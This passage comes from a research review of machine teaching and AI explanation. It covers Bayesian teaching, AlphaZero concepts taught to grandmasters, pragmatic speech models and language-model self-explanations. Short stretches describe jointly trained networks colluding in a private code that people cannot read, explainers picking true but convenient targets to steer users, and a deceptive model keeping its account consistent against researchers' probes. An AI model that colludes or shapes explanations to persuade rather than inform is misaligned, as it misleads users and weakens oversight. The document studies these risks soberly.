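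They also distinguish auditing from collaboration. An auditor knows the right answers and wants to learn what the model will do, so the model's behaviour is a suitable target. A doctor who works with an AI may be less likely than the AI to be right. They argue that the target should then also include how the explanation leads her to the right answer.

This answers the objection in principle but creates a practical problem, because the teacher must know the truth to choose evidence that leads the doctor to it. The designers of an experiment know the truth, but a system in a hospital has only its own diagnosis. If it relies on that diagnosis, it will choose evidence to support it whether or not it is correct.

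A more modest target would be the probability that the diagnosis is correct. If the detector is right on 70% of X-rays like this one, a good explanation should leave the doctor about 70% confident in the diagnosis, not 99%. Bayesian teaching can express this target, but it needs reliable error rates for the right group of cases, such as patients who have had surgery, and a learner model that predicts how confident a doctor will be. The learner model in the pneumothorax study couldn't do this, because it predicts near-certainty after four X-rays.

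The mathematics also doesn't specify who chooses the target. It finds evidence for whatever target it is given, trivial or important. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or a healthcare organisation to understand and do. These three may want different things from the same X-ray. If a developer fixes the target in advance, they have no say in it, but a system that lets users ask follow-up questions could give them some choice.

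### Causes, remedies and grounds for appeal

Some of the facts users want are easy to express as targets. For example, to find out whether income causes the lending model to reject someone, the system can change only the income and see whether the decision changes. The result is a fact about the model, so it can be a target. The 2014 teaching experiments already used causal networks as hypotheses.

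Suppose a pneumothorax detector responds to the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Well-chosen examples could teach a radiologist that drains lead to a positive diagnosis, and she would then predict the detector very well. To see that the detector is useless for untreated patients, she also has to know that the disease comes before the drain. She does know this, but the learner model doesn't include causes outside the detector, so it can't identify the detector's reliance on drains as the most important thing to teach her.

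A remedy needs similar outside knowledge. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) recommends contrastive explanations for people affected by automated decisions, partly because a contrast for one case is easier to produce than an explanation of the whole model. A rejected applicant with an income of 40 thousand could see an otherwise identical applicant with 50 thousand whom the model accepted. This shows her what the model would have done at the higher income, but not how to earn more, or whether changing jobs to do so would count against her because the model also uses time in the same job. The target would have to combine the model's rule with the changes she can make.

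Grounds for appeal include both facts and judgements. If the lender recorded her income as 40 thousand when it is 55 thousand, the system can reveal the error by showing her the figure it used. It can also show two applicants who received different decisions and differ only in postcode. Whether that difference is unlawful or unfair depends on a standard that the model doesn't contain. The system can supply evidence, but it can't make the conclusion its target unless someone has specified the standard.

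The lender also controls the explanation, whereas cooperative inference assumes a teacher who wants the learner to find out what she needs to know. A lender who wants to avoid appeals could choose the target "your income was below the cutoff" and teach it honestly and efficiently without mentioning the postcode. The applicant would score perfectly on a test of that target. If she expects a helpful teacher, she may also conclude that nothing else mattered. A better model of the learner wouldn't protect her, because it would only help the lender teach the convenient target more effectively. She would need the right to choose the target, or a regulator to choose it for her.

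## Trained teachers: neural networks and AlphaZero's chess concepts

In the systems described so far, researchers wrote down how the learner reasons and used a formula to pick what to show. A neural network can instead learn to teach by practising on another network. Researchers have tried this with simple shapes and categories. In chess, they have used one network to select which of another network's concepts are worth teaching to grandmasters. In both cases the lessons are tried out on a machine, so a lesson that works there may still fail with people.

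### Networks that invent a private code

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch trained pairs of networks, a teacher and a student, on small teaching tasks. The teacher receives a concept, such as a particular rectangle, along with the student's latest guess, and outputs an example. The student receives the example and guesses again. The training procedure then measures how far the guess is from the concept.

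Researchers usually train such pairs jointly, adjusting both networks to reduce the student's error. That error doesn't depend on whether the teacher's examples are typical of the concept or even belong to it. If the teacher happens to produce a picture of a giraffe for "dog" and the student answers "dog", training reinforces that pairing in both networks. They end up with a code that works between them but that no one else can understand. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), a short account of the same work, describes this as collusion.

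In the lending model, such a code could badly mislead a person. Suppose jointly trained networks use "income 40, rejected" for a cutoff of 30 and "income 20, rejected" for a cutoff of 50. The student always recovers the cutoff, so the transmission index is 1. But a person who takes the cards at face value will be certain of the wrong cutoff when it is 30 and undecided when it is 50. Her average belief in the truth is 25%, which is worse than guessing. Cooperative inference could never produce this code, because "income 40, rejected" is false under a cutoff of 30, and a zero in the matrix stays zero no matter how many times the two parties divide the rows and columns.

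### Training the student first

Milli and her colleagues avoid private codes by training the networks in turn. In the first stage, the student sees random but true examples of each concept and learns to guess the concept from them. When the examples are points inside a rectangle, it learns to guess only rectangles that contain all the points.

In the second stage, only the teacher learns. A point outside the rectangle would now lead the student to a wrong answer, so the teacher learns to keep its points inside, although no rule requires this. Like the human teachers in the rectangle game, it ends up marking opposite corners.

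The two stages correspond to a single round of cooperative inference that starts from random selection. Milli and colleagues tried further rounds, but these did not make the examples easier to interpret. They also tried training both networks jointly after the first stage, but the results were no more interpretable than those of joint training from scratch. So even with a sensible starting point, the student has to stay fixed while the teacher learns, or the two will develop their own code that is hard to interpret.

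The researchers compared the trained teachers with strategies that seemed natural to them for each task.

| Concept to teach | What the teacher shows after training in turn | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Two points near opposite corners | Closer to the corners than random or jointly trained examples |
| A category of lines with two typical lengths | One line near each typical length | Closer to those lengths than random or jointly trained examples |
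| One to three required properties of an image (size, colour, shape, border) | Two images that share only the required properties | 87% of pairs, against 36% of random pairs and 0% of jointly trained ones |
| A group in a family tree of animals | Two animals whose smallest shared group is the target | 100% of pairs, against at most 20% of jointly trained ones |

To teach "red", for instance, the teacher shows a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. To teach "ape", it could show an orangutan and a siamang (a kind of gibbon), because two gibbons would suggest a narrower group.

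### What people learned from the trained teacher

Milli and her colleagues tested two of the tasks on online workers. In the first test, 60 people tried to learn ten categories of lines, each with two typical lengths. Half saw two examples chosen by the teacher, and half saw two random examples. Everyone then rated how likely five new lines were to belong to the category, which counted as learned only if all five ratings were on the correct side of the scale. People with the teacher's examples learned 18% of the categories on average, compared with 8% for people with random examples. The best learner in the first group learned 70%, and the best in the second learned 20%.

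In the second test, 80 people saw two examples of a concept such as "red" and sorted four new images, half of which fitted the concept. They sorted 76% correctly with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones.

Both differences are statistically significant, but people learned much less than the student network did, probably because they began with different expectations. The student had seen only categories with two typical lengths. Many people seemed to assume that each category had just one, and so to infer from a short line and a long line that everything in between belonged too. In the second test, people tended to give colour too much weight.

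A teacher that anticipated the first mistake would show a medium-length line and label it as outside the category. Training gave the teacher no incentive to do this, because its student never made the mistake and the task allowed only examples that belonged to the category. Training the student on true examples ties the lesson to what the examples actually are, but it doesn't give the student a person's expectations.

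Neither test showed people the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the claim that people can't understand private codes is based on how much those examples differ from the strategies the researchers expected. The claim is very plausible, but it would have been easy to check.

### A learner that expects a helpful teacher

The student in these experiments learns as if its examples were chosen at random. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, by Luyao Yuan and colleagues, lets the learner use the fact that a teacher selected the examples. The method is meant for models with continuous parameters, such as the weights of a classifier, where Sinkhorn iteration is impractical because it needs a finite list of hypotheses.

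An ordinary learner of this kind has parameters ω and takes a small step after each example to reduce its error. The teacher looks at a random batch of perhaps 20 examples and picks the one that would leave the learner closest to the true parameters, ω*:

choose (x, y) to minimise ‖ω − η ∂l/∂ω − ω*‖²

Here x is the case, y is its label, l is the learner's error on the example, and η sets the size of the step. The first two terms give the learner's parameters after the step, so the whole expression is the squared distance between those parameters and the true ones.

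The teacher-aware learner adjusts its parameters to make the example's label more probable, as usual, and also to make it more probable that a helpful teacher would have picked that example from the batch.

Suppose a scoring model has one weight for income and one for debt, and the learner starts with both at zero. The batch contains one case that would reveal the income weight and another, otherwise equivalent, that would reveal the debt weight. The teacher shows the income case. An ordinary learner changes its income weight and leaves the debt weight at zero. A teacher-aware learner can also infer that the debt weight is smaller, because the teacher would otherwise have shown the debt case.

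The teacher in this arrangement wrongly assumes that the learner is ordinary, but Yuan and colleagues show that the learner still gains from knowing how the teacher chooses.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

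AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the activity in one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, so that the product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with worse ones from the same search:

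minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it tends to set most of them to zero. The result is a fairly simple property that the preferred plan has more of at each step. Some good plans work by avoiding something, and for these the inequality runs the other way.

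To find knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

A concept found this way has no name. To illustrate it, Schut and colleagues search for other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same weights satisfy the inequalities. Each prototype comes with the continuation AlphaZero selects, so a player can treat it as a chess puzzle with a solution.

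### Which concepts can another network learn?

Many of the concepts were useless for teaching because they applied to a single position or were already familiar to players. Schut and colleagues first removed those that another network couldn't learn from examples. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes, then tested how often it chose the teacher's move in the others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

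After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's normal training. This stage of the selection removed 97.6% of the concepts.

However, when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes also improved more than students trained on random positions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from prototypes being good training material in general, rather than from the concept they illustrate.

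The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

Schut and colleagues use the student network as a learner model to choose the target inference, whereas Bayesian teaching uses its learner model to choose the evidence. This partly addresses the concern that somebody has to decide what is worth explaining, but it bases the choice on what a machine can learn rather than on the user's interests.

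### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, studied the surviving concepts. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. The puzzles were split at random between the first and last stages.

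| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, and the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives that player's final score as 44%. Both figures fit a final score of 7 out of 16, so the 15 may be a misprint.

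In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice would normally lose, but White stands better because the pawn advance has exposed Black's king. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

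A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, so this tests fidelity, like the tests with image classifiers. But in chess, a player who learns to predict a much stronger program also learns to play better moves. In the pneumothorax study, learning to predict the detector did not guarantee that radiologists would make better diagnoses, because the detector was often wrong.

### What a control group would have shown

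All four players improved, but without a control group the study can't show that the concepts were the reason. A player who has just seen a dozen strange but excellent solutions may start looking for strange moves everywhere, and would then do better on any set of puzzles like these. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that players at this level already routinely look for unobvious ideas, which is reasonable but untested.

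Some of the student networks trained on random positions, which provided a comparison that the grandmaster study lacked. Because each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have run a similar check by testing every player, before and after the lesson, on some puzzles from another player's concepts. An equal improvement on those puzzles would have suggested that the gains came from practice or a general change of attitude. However, the extra puzzles would have taken the players a lot of time, and world champions are hard to recruit.

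The statistics are also weaker than the article suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would almost rule out chance. But the players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Since scores change by whole puzzles, the ordinary standard error across these 13 concepts can't be lower than about 0.32. A test that counts only the direction of the ten changes gives p = 0.11. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

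Chess lessons for ordinary players are easier to control. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught two basic tactics, forks and pins, by recommending moves. It compared recommendations with no explanation, with a placebo explanation, and with an explanation that a player could act on. The placebo is useful because people may try harder when they see anything that looks like an explanation.

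*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides better-controlled evidence that people can learn a strategy that a machine discovered. The 1,155 paid participants collected points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, which goes against most people's instincts. Participants were divided into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the strategy, and the other 15 populations contained only people.

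In the later generations, each player saw the average scores of five earlier players, picked one and watched that player's moves. Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, just one discovered the best strategy. In the 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it by watching, and it survived in every later generation in 9 of them. Between 30% and 50% of the people in these mixed populations described the strategy correctly in writing.

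This shows that a machine's discovery can spread among people who would almost never have made it themselves. But that strategy was easy to pass on, because anyone can state it in a sentence and the scores made its value obvious. AlphaZero's concepts are much harder to pass on. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

### Choosing a student that resembles people

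All 13 concepts in the grandmaster study had passed the test with the student network, and the players improved on eight of them. This doesn't show that the filter helped, because the players never studied any concepts it had rejected and might have learned those just as well. Yang, Folke and Shafto's advice to test explanations that the learner model predicts will fail applies here too. Including a few rejected concepts among the 13 would have given some idea of whether concepts that are hard for a machine to learn are also hard for grandmasters.

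There are reasons to doubt that it does. Schut and colleagues conceded in the preprint that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people. The student was an earlier version of the teacher, with the same kind of network and the same history of self-play, so it could probably pick up patterns that a human player doesn't perceive. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. AlphaZero's new concepts also came from late layers.

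A better student might be a network trained to imitate human players, including their habits and blind spots. It would be slow to learn plans that break the usual principles, and human players probably need the most examples for those plans too. The researchers could then adjust the network until it had difficulty with the same concepts as people. In the simpler tasks, the equivalent would be a student that expects one typical length and gives too much weight to colour.

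Another approach is to test an explanation without a student, then check the test against people's judgements. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used language models to write explanations of why a chess engine prefers one move to another. Each explanation consists of motifs, which are statements such as "Black has a pawn on d6" that a computer can check in any position. A good motif should be true in positions where the better move has preserved an advantage. It should be false after the weaker move and in similar-looking positions where a later mistake has lost the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups, measured on positions the language model hasn't seen.

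This test detects statements that fit the examples only by chance. When the researchers simply asked the models for motifs, average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. They then had each model build a collection of motifs that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and explained individual moves with motifs from that collection. The averages rose to between 17% and 30%.

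Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 49.8% to 71.5%, so the overall preference could be due to chance. On questions where the players were unanimous, the figure was 77.5%. The players did not have to find a move afterwards, so the study measures which explanations experts prefer, not what they learn from them. The two could differ greatly for a concept that is new to people, because an expert may well prefer the explanation that agrees with what she already knows.

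## Explanation as conversation: pragmatic models and language-model explainers

The grandmasters could see that AlphaZero attacked with its bishop before retreating, but they couldn't ask it why. In everyday life, people usually explain things in answer to a question, and the question reveals something about what the asker has misunderstood. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people use context to work out what a speaker means, and some of its mathematical models are closely related to cooperative inference. These models have become more relevant to machine learning now that people can question a language model in ordinary words, including about its own behaviour.

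### From literal meaning to intended meaning

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Acts model in 2012, four years after Goodman and Shafto presented their model of teaching. It describes a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who chooses words for that listener, and a more sophisticated listener who reasons about the speaker. Feng and Tan, in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, a short preprint from 2022, apply the model to AI systems. Their equations amount to this:

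P_literal(w | x) ∝ [x is true in w] × P(w)

P_speaker(x | w) ∝ exp[α × ln P_literal(w | x)]

P_listener(w | x) ∝ P_speaker(x | w) P(w)

Here x is a message and w is a possible state of the world. The square bracket is 1 if the message is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The speaker prefers messages that leave the literal listener with little uncertainty about the true state. Since exp[α × ln P] equals P^α, this is the teacher's equation from the rectangle game, with sentences instead of labelled points.

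Suppose a lending model has rejected an applicant whose income was too low, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that her postcode also counted against her. The lender can say "your income was too low" or "your income was too low and your postcode counted against you". The short message is true whether or not her postcode counted, so a literal listener stays at 50% after hearing it. If her postcode did count, the speaker (with α = 1) gives the full message two thirds of the time, because it removes the listener's uncertainty. A reasoning listener who hears the short message therefore raises her probability that only income counted from 50% to 75%.

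In the two-by-two example, the figure after one round was the same for both rejected applicants. Users of the Rational Speech Acts model normally stop after a round or two instead of continuing until the numbers settle, and stopping early is probably closer to what people do.

Pragmatic models also often include a penalty for the effort each message takes. If this penalty halves the longer message's weight in the speaker's choice, a lender who used the postcode will give the short message half the time instead of a third. The applicant's belief that only income counted then rises to just 67%. A listener should therefore infer less from an omission when saying more takes effort.

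### What the asker finds surprising

In these examples the speaker knows what the listener believes at the start. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, model an explainer, Alice, who has to work this out from the questions of a listener, Bob. Bob asks "why?" when something happens that his picture of the world made very unlikely. Alice infers what he must be getting wrong and chooses what to say to correct it.

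The test case is a small town with two convenience stores, a bank and a cash machine. Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack, and would normally walk to the nearest store. But the main street may be closed for a parade, one store may be closed for renovation, the bank workers may be on strike, and Alice may need cash. Bob may believe any combination of these four things, so there are 16 possible sets of beliefs. Alice initially assumes that he most likely expects nothing unusual. Partway there, Bob asks why they are going this way.

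Bob's earlier silence is also evidence about his beliefs. Suppose he asks about 80% of the steps that surprise him and 1% of those that don't. He said nothing at the first turn but asked at the second. The probability of this behaviour is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, if his beliefs made both turns surprising, and 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, if they made only the second surprising. Alice should therefore multiply her odds that only the second turn surprised him, rather than both, by about five.

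She then chooses among the true things she could say. The value of a message u is

V(u) = E[Σ γᵏ p(e_t+k | m after u)]

where m is Bob's set of beliefs, e_t is the event he asked about and e_t+k is the event k steps later. The sum adds up how expected each of these events would be once Bob had heard the message. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to events further ahead, and E averages over Alice's uncertainty about Bob's beliefs. Alice picks messages with probability proportional to exp[β(V(u) − c(u))], where β sets how strongly she prefers the best one. The cost c(u) rises with every statement she makes, and rises further if Bob already knows it. Chandra and colleagues call this extra charge a social cost, because telling people what they already know can seem condescending.

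Chandra and colleagues showed 15 such scenarios to 100 people online, each of whom saw nine, and excluded five people who often failed the comprehension checks. Participants read which conditions applied, watched Alice and Bob's walk, and ticked which of the four statements, if any, Alice should make. The researchers then compared how often people chose each statement with the predictions of the full model and of four altered versions.

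| Version of the model | Share of variation explained (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice always assumes Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores what will surprise Bob later | 0.81 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |
| No social cost, but another round of reasoning about the listener | 0.73 |

Two scenarios show where the parts matter. In one, telling Bob that Alice needs cash and the bank is shut fully answers his question. People still added that the main street was closed, because Bob would otherwise wonder about the route back from the cash machine. In the other, Bob didn't question a step east and asked only when they turned south. People preferred to tell him that Alice didn't need cash rather than that the nearer store was closed, because his earlier silence suggested he already knew about the store.

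The table gives little support to the theory's claim that explainers infer Bob's beliefs, since replacing that inference with a fixed assumption lowers the fit by only 0.02. The fixed assumption is still about what Bob believes, and it is usually a good one because most people out for a walk expect an ordinary walk. The study is therefore better evidence that people fit explanations to a typical asker than that they infer what a particular asker believes.

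The large effect of the social cost also has more than one possible cause. When Bob asks about a detour for cash, nobody tells him that the main street is open, which may be because he already knows it or because it is irrelevant to his question. Chandra and colleagues also fitted each version's settings to the same answers they used to judge it. Since no one in Bob's position actually received an explanation, the experiment measures which explanations people consider good, but not whether they work.

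Even so, the model uses the user's question to help pick the target, which example selection does not do. Suppose a user looks through a classifier's labels without comment and then asks why it labeled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". She evidently expected "barn", and she probably had no trouble with the earlier photographs. Four well-chosen pictures of barns and flagpoles would mostly show her things she already knows. She needs to be told that the classifier responded to the weathervane.

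Chandra and colleagues have applied the idea to programming. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists gives an empty piece of text, which surprises even experienced programmers. When a user asks about a result like this, their tool looks for a faulty version of the language's rules that would have led the user to expect something else. It then explains the rule that the faulty version gets wrong. For the empty lists, it explains that the plus sign converts anything that isn't a number into text and joins the pieces.

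This works because JavaScript has exact rules and programmers tend to misunderstand them in a limited number of ways. An image classifier has no such rules to compare with a user's beliefs. People also ask questions without holding a false belief. In the paper's chess example, someone who asks why an expert gave up her queen for a pawn may know the rules but not have seen the checkmate several moves ahead.

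### When the explainer wants a yes

Alice wants Bob to understand, but Feng and Tan argue from the model that a reasoning listener will ask whether the speaker is explaining or persuading. The same explanation can then seem trustworthy to one person and deceptive to another. They didn't test this, but the lending example shows how it would work.

Suppose the applicant thinks there is an even chance that the lender never admits to using postcodes and so always gives the short message. If the postcode counted, the probability of hearing "your income was too low" is then the average of ⅓ and 1, or ⅔. Her belief that only income counted rises to 60% instead of 75%. If she is certain that the lender hides the postcode, the same true message leaves her at 50%.

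She can also learn about the lender from the message. An honest lender would give the short version two thirds of the time overall, while a secretive one would always give it, so hearing it raises her suspicion that the lender is secretive from 50% to 60%. If she wrongly trusts a secretive lender, she will be 75% sure that her postcode played no part, whether or not it did.

Owners of AI systems often have a reason to prefer that users accept an output rather than understand it. For example, a company might charge a hospital for each of its system's X-ray readings that a doctor accepts. The company and the doctor both want her to accept correct readings, but the company also earns more if she accepts wrong ones. Their interests therefore differ when a reading is wrong, which is when an explanation could prevent harm by giving her a reason to doubt it.

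In the equations, the cooperative speaker's reward is the listener's belief in the truth. If the reward is the chance of acceptance instead, the true state drops out, and the speaker chooses whatever convinces the listener most. An undated blog post, *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, gives a formula for what an explanation e of an input x should do to the belief in an answer y:

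P(y | x, e) = [P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)] × P(y | x)

The fraction is 1 if the explanation is equally likely whatever the answer. Let y be the claim that the detector's diagnosis is correct, and suppose the detector is right 70% of the time. If a convincing explanation accompanies 90% of correct diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones, seeing one should raise the doctor's confidence to about 88%. If it accompanies 90% of both kinds, her confidence should stay at 70%, however persuasive she finds it.

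Few people will make that calculation. Players of the rectangle game who knew that their partner was unhelpful still drew much the same rectangles as they would have if the points were random. Li and Yin showed that software can tune explanations to steer users' decisions without their noticing, so a system's owner has more ways to persuade than a stranger who can only label a few points. A company that loses customers when it misleads them has some reason to be candid, but only if those customers find out. Anyone who relies on the cooperative model therefore needs evidence about the explainer's incentives, such as how the company earns its money or whether an outsider checks the explanations.

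Feng and Tan also criticise the explanations that people write as training data for AI. Annotators write as if their readers believe a person is talking to them, but readers who know that a machine produced the text may interpret it differently. Feng and Tan reject passing the AI off as human to remove this mismatch, because users who discovered the deception might stop trusting the system. They suggest that annotators should instead imagine they are the AI, and that designers should record how users react to different explanations and adjust to each user. For example, a heatmap might need different colours for a colour-blind user who can't read one in red and green.

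### Replies from the user

So far the listener's only contribution has been a question. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, set out rules for a longer exchange in which the human and the machine both make predictions and explain them. After receiving a prediction and an explanation, each party sends back one of four kinds of reply:

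- "Ratify" means that it agrees with both.
- "Revise" means that it has changed its own view and now agrees.
- "Refute" means that it disagrees and hasn't changed its view.
- "Reject" means that it accepts neither part, for instance because it can't make sense of them.

An exchange counts as intelligible to the human if the human ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. The same test applies to the machine, and an exchange that passes both tests is two-way intelligible. A limit on repeated replies ensures that the conversation ends.

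For example, a machine might get the right answer by luck and explain it with gibberish. The human refutes the explanation and gives a proper one. If the machine then revises its model but keeps producing gibberish, the exchange is intelligible to the machine but not to the human. If a machine's explanation teaches the human something, so that the human revises their view and the machine then ratifies the new view, the exchange is intelligible to both.

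Baskar and colleagues applied the scheme to an earlier study in which a senior radiologist judged a system's explanations for classifying 30 chest X-rays by whether they showed Covid-19. The radiologist ratified 17 explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2. Only the 17 ratified explanations count as intelligible. Yet in one of the other cases, the radiologist objected that the explanation had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung, an objection that required understanding the explanation. Baskar and colleagues exclude such cases because a refutation alone doesn't show whether the person understood the explanation.

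Ratifying has the opposite weakness. A doctor can agree with an explanation because she already held that view, as many did when they certified the pneumothorax detector. A machine that revises its model to match a mistaken doctor's view will also pass the test in both directions. Baskar and colleagues prove that two parties who reach agreement will also agree with the truth if one of them has learned the answer from an infallible source. Without such a source, they may agree on a mistake. The rules also assume a shared standard for when two explanations mean the same thing, which is hard to define for ordinary language.

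Language models make it much easier to hold an explanatory conversation, though not necessarily to check it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model should lead this conversation. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation over several turns in which the model works out what the user knows and actively helps the user understand the model. If a user has said she knows nothing about string theory, the model should remember this and, without being asked, offer an explanation she can follow. They refer to the Rational Speech Acts model and think some simulation of the user's interpretation is probably necessary.

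One of their imagined uses extends the chess study. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles just beyond her current ability and answer her questions about them. In the original study, the puzzles stayed the same whatever the grandmasters found difficult.

The proposal depends on the model being cooperative. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that misleads its users, and recommend examining the internals directly where safety is at stake. They also suggest combining the two approaches by having researchers alter parts of a network while the model describes what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its account consistent with evidence the researchers can observe.

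Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and good ones would be difficult. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two people rarely receive the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, which requires evidence that the models respond as people do.

### Do language models adapt to the learner?

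*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* tested a dozen language models from 2025 and earlier on the path-network task with a simulated student. The student earns points by moving down the network but knows only some of its connections. In an example from the instructions, the student's route earns 4 points. Revealing one connection would raise this to 6, while revealing another would add nothing.

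The ideal teacher works backwards from the route. A student who passed up an easy gain probably didn't know about it. The value of revealing a connection x is

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × [V(K plus x) − V(K)]

where K is a set of connections the student might know and V is the most points the student could earn with that knowledge. This resembles Alice's inference about Bob, with a route in place of a question.

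Most of the language models scored close to this ideal teacher, which also described their choices better than rules of thumb such as revealing the connection with the biggest rewards. Human teachers had fallen into two groups, one that reasoned about the student and one that used shortcuts. The networks that were hard for people also tended to be hard for seven of the models, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89.

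However, the researchers then asked some of the models to mark, before teaching, three connections the student probably didn't know. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The models marked sensible connections but taught no better afterwards, and some taught worse. If a model chose what to reveal by estimating the student's knowledge, one might expect the exercise to help, unless the model was already estimating as well as it could. The paper accepts that a model may have learned to match routes to good choices without representing the student at all.

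That may not matter to a user who only wants a useful explanation, but it matters more if the shortcut doesn't fit how the user reasons. Every student in this experiment was a program that planned perfectly with what it knew, and a new one appeared on each trial. The models never had to keep track of one confused person over a long conversation, which is what Kim and colleagues want them to do.

### Can people predict a model from its own explanation?

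A language model can also be the system being explained. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then had them predict its answer to a related question. For example, a question about whether all birds fly might be followed by one about whether some birds do. Participants made some predictions with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and some without it.

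| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance, while confidence rose by more than a point. The participants' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but at other times they gave a plausible detail that didn't determine the new answer. One participant read that a mail carrier's job is safer than more dangerous ones, concluded that the model would call police officers dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

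Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. Explanations raised the models' accuracy far more than people's, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. A model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance on yes-or-no questions. This result gives little support for replacing users with simulated ones.

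It also limits what to conclude from the most favourable evidence on self-explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with other language models as the predictors. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The predictors then guessed what it would say about a second patient who differed in at most two respects. To score the explanations, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

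gain score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

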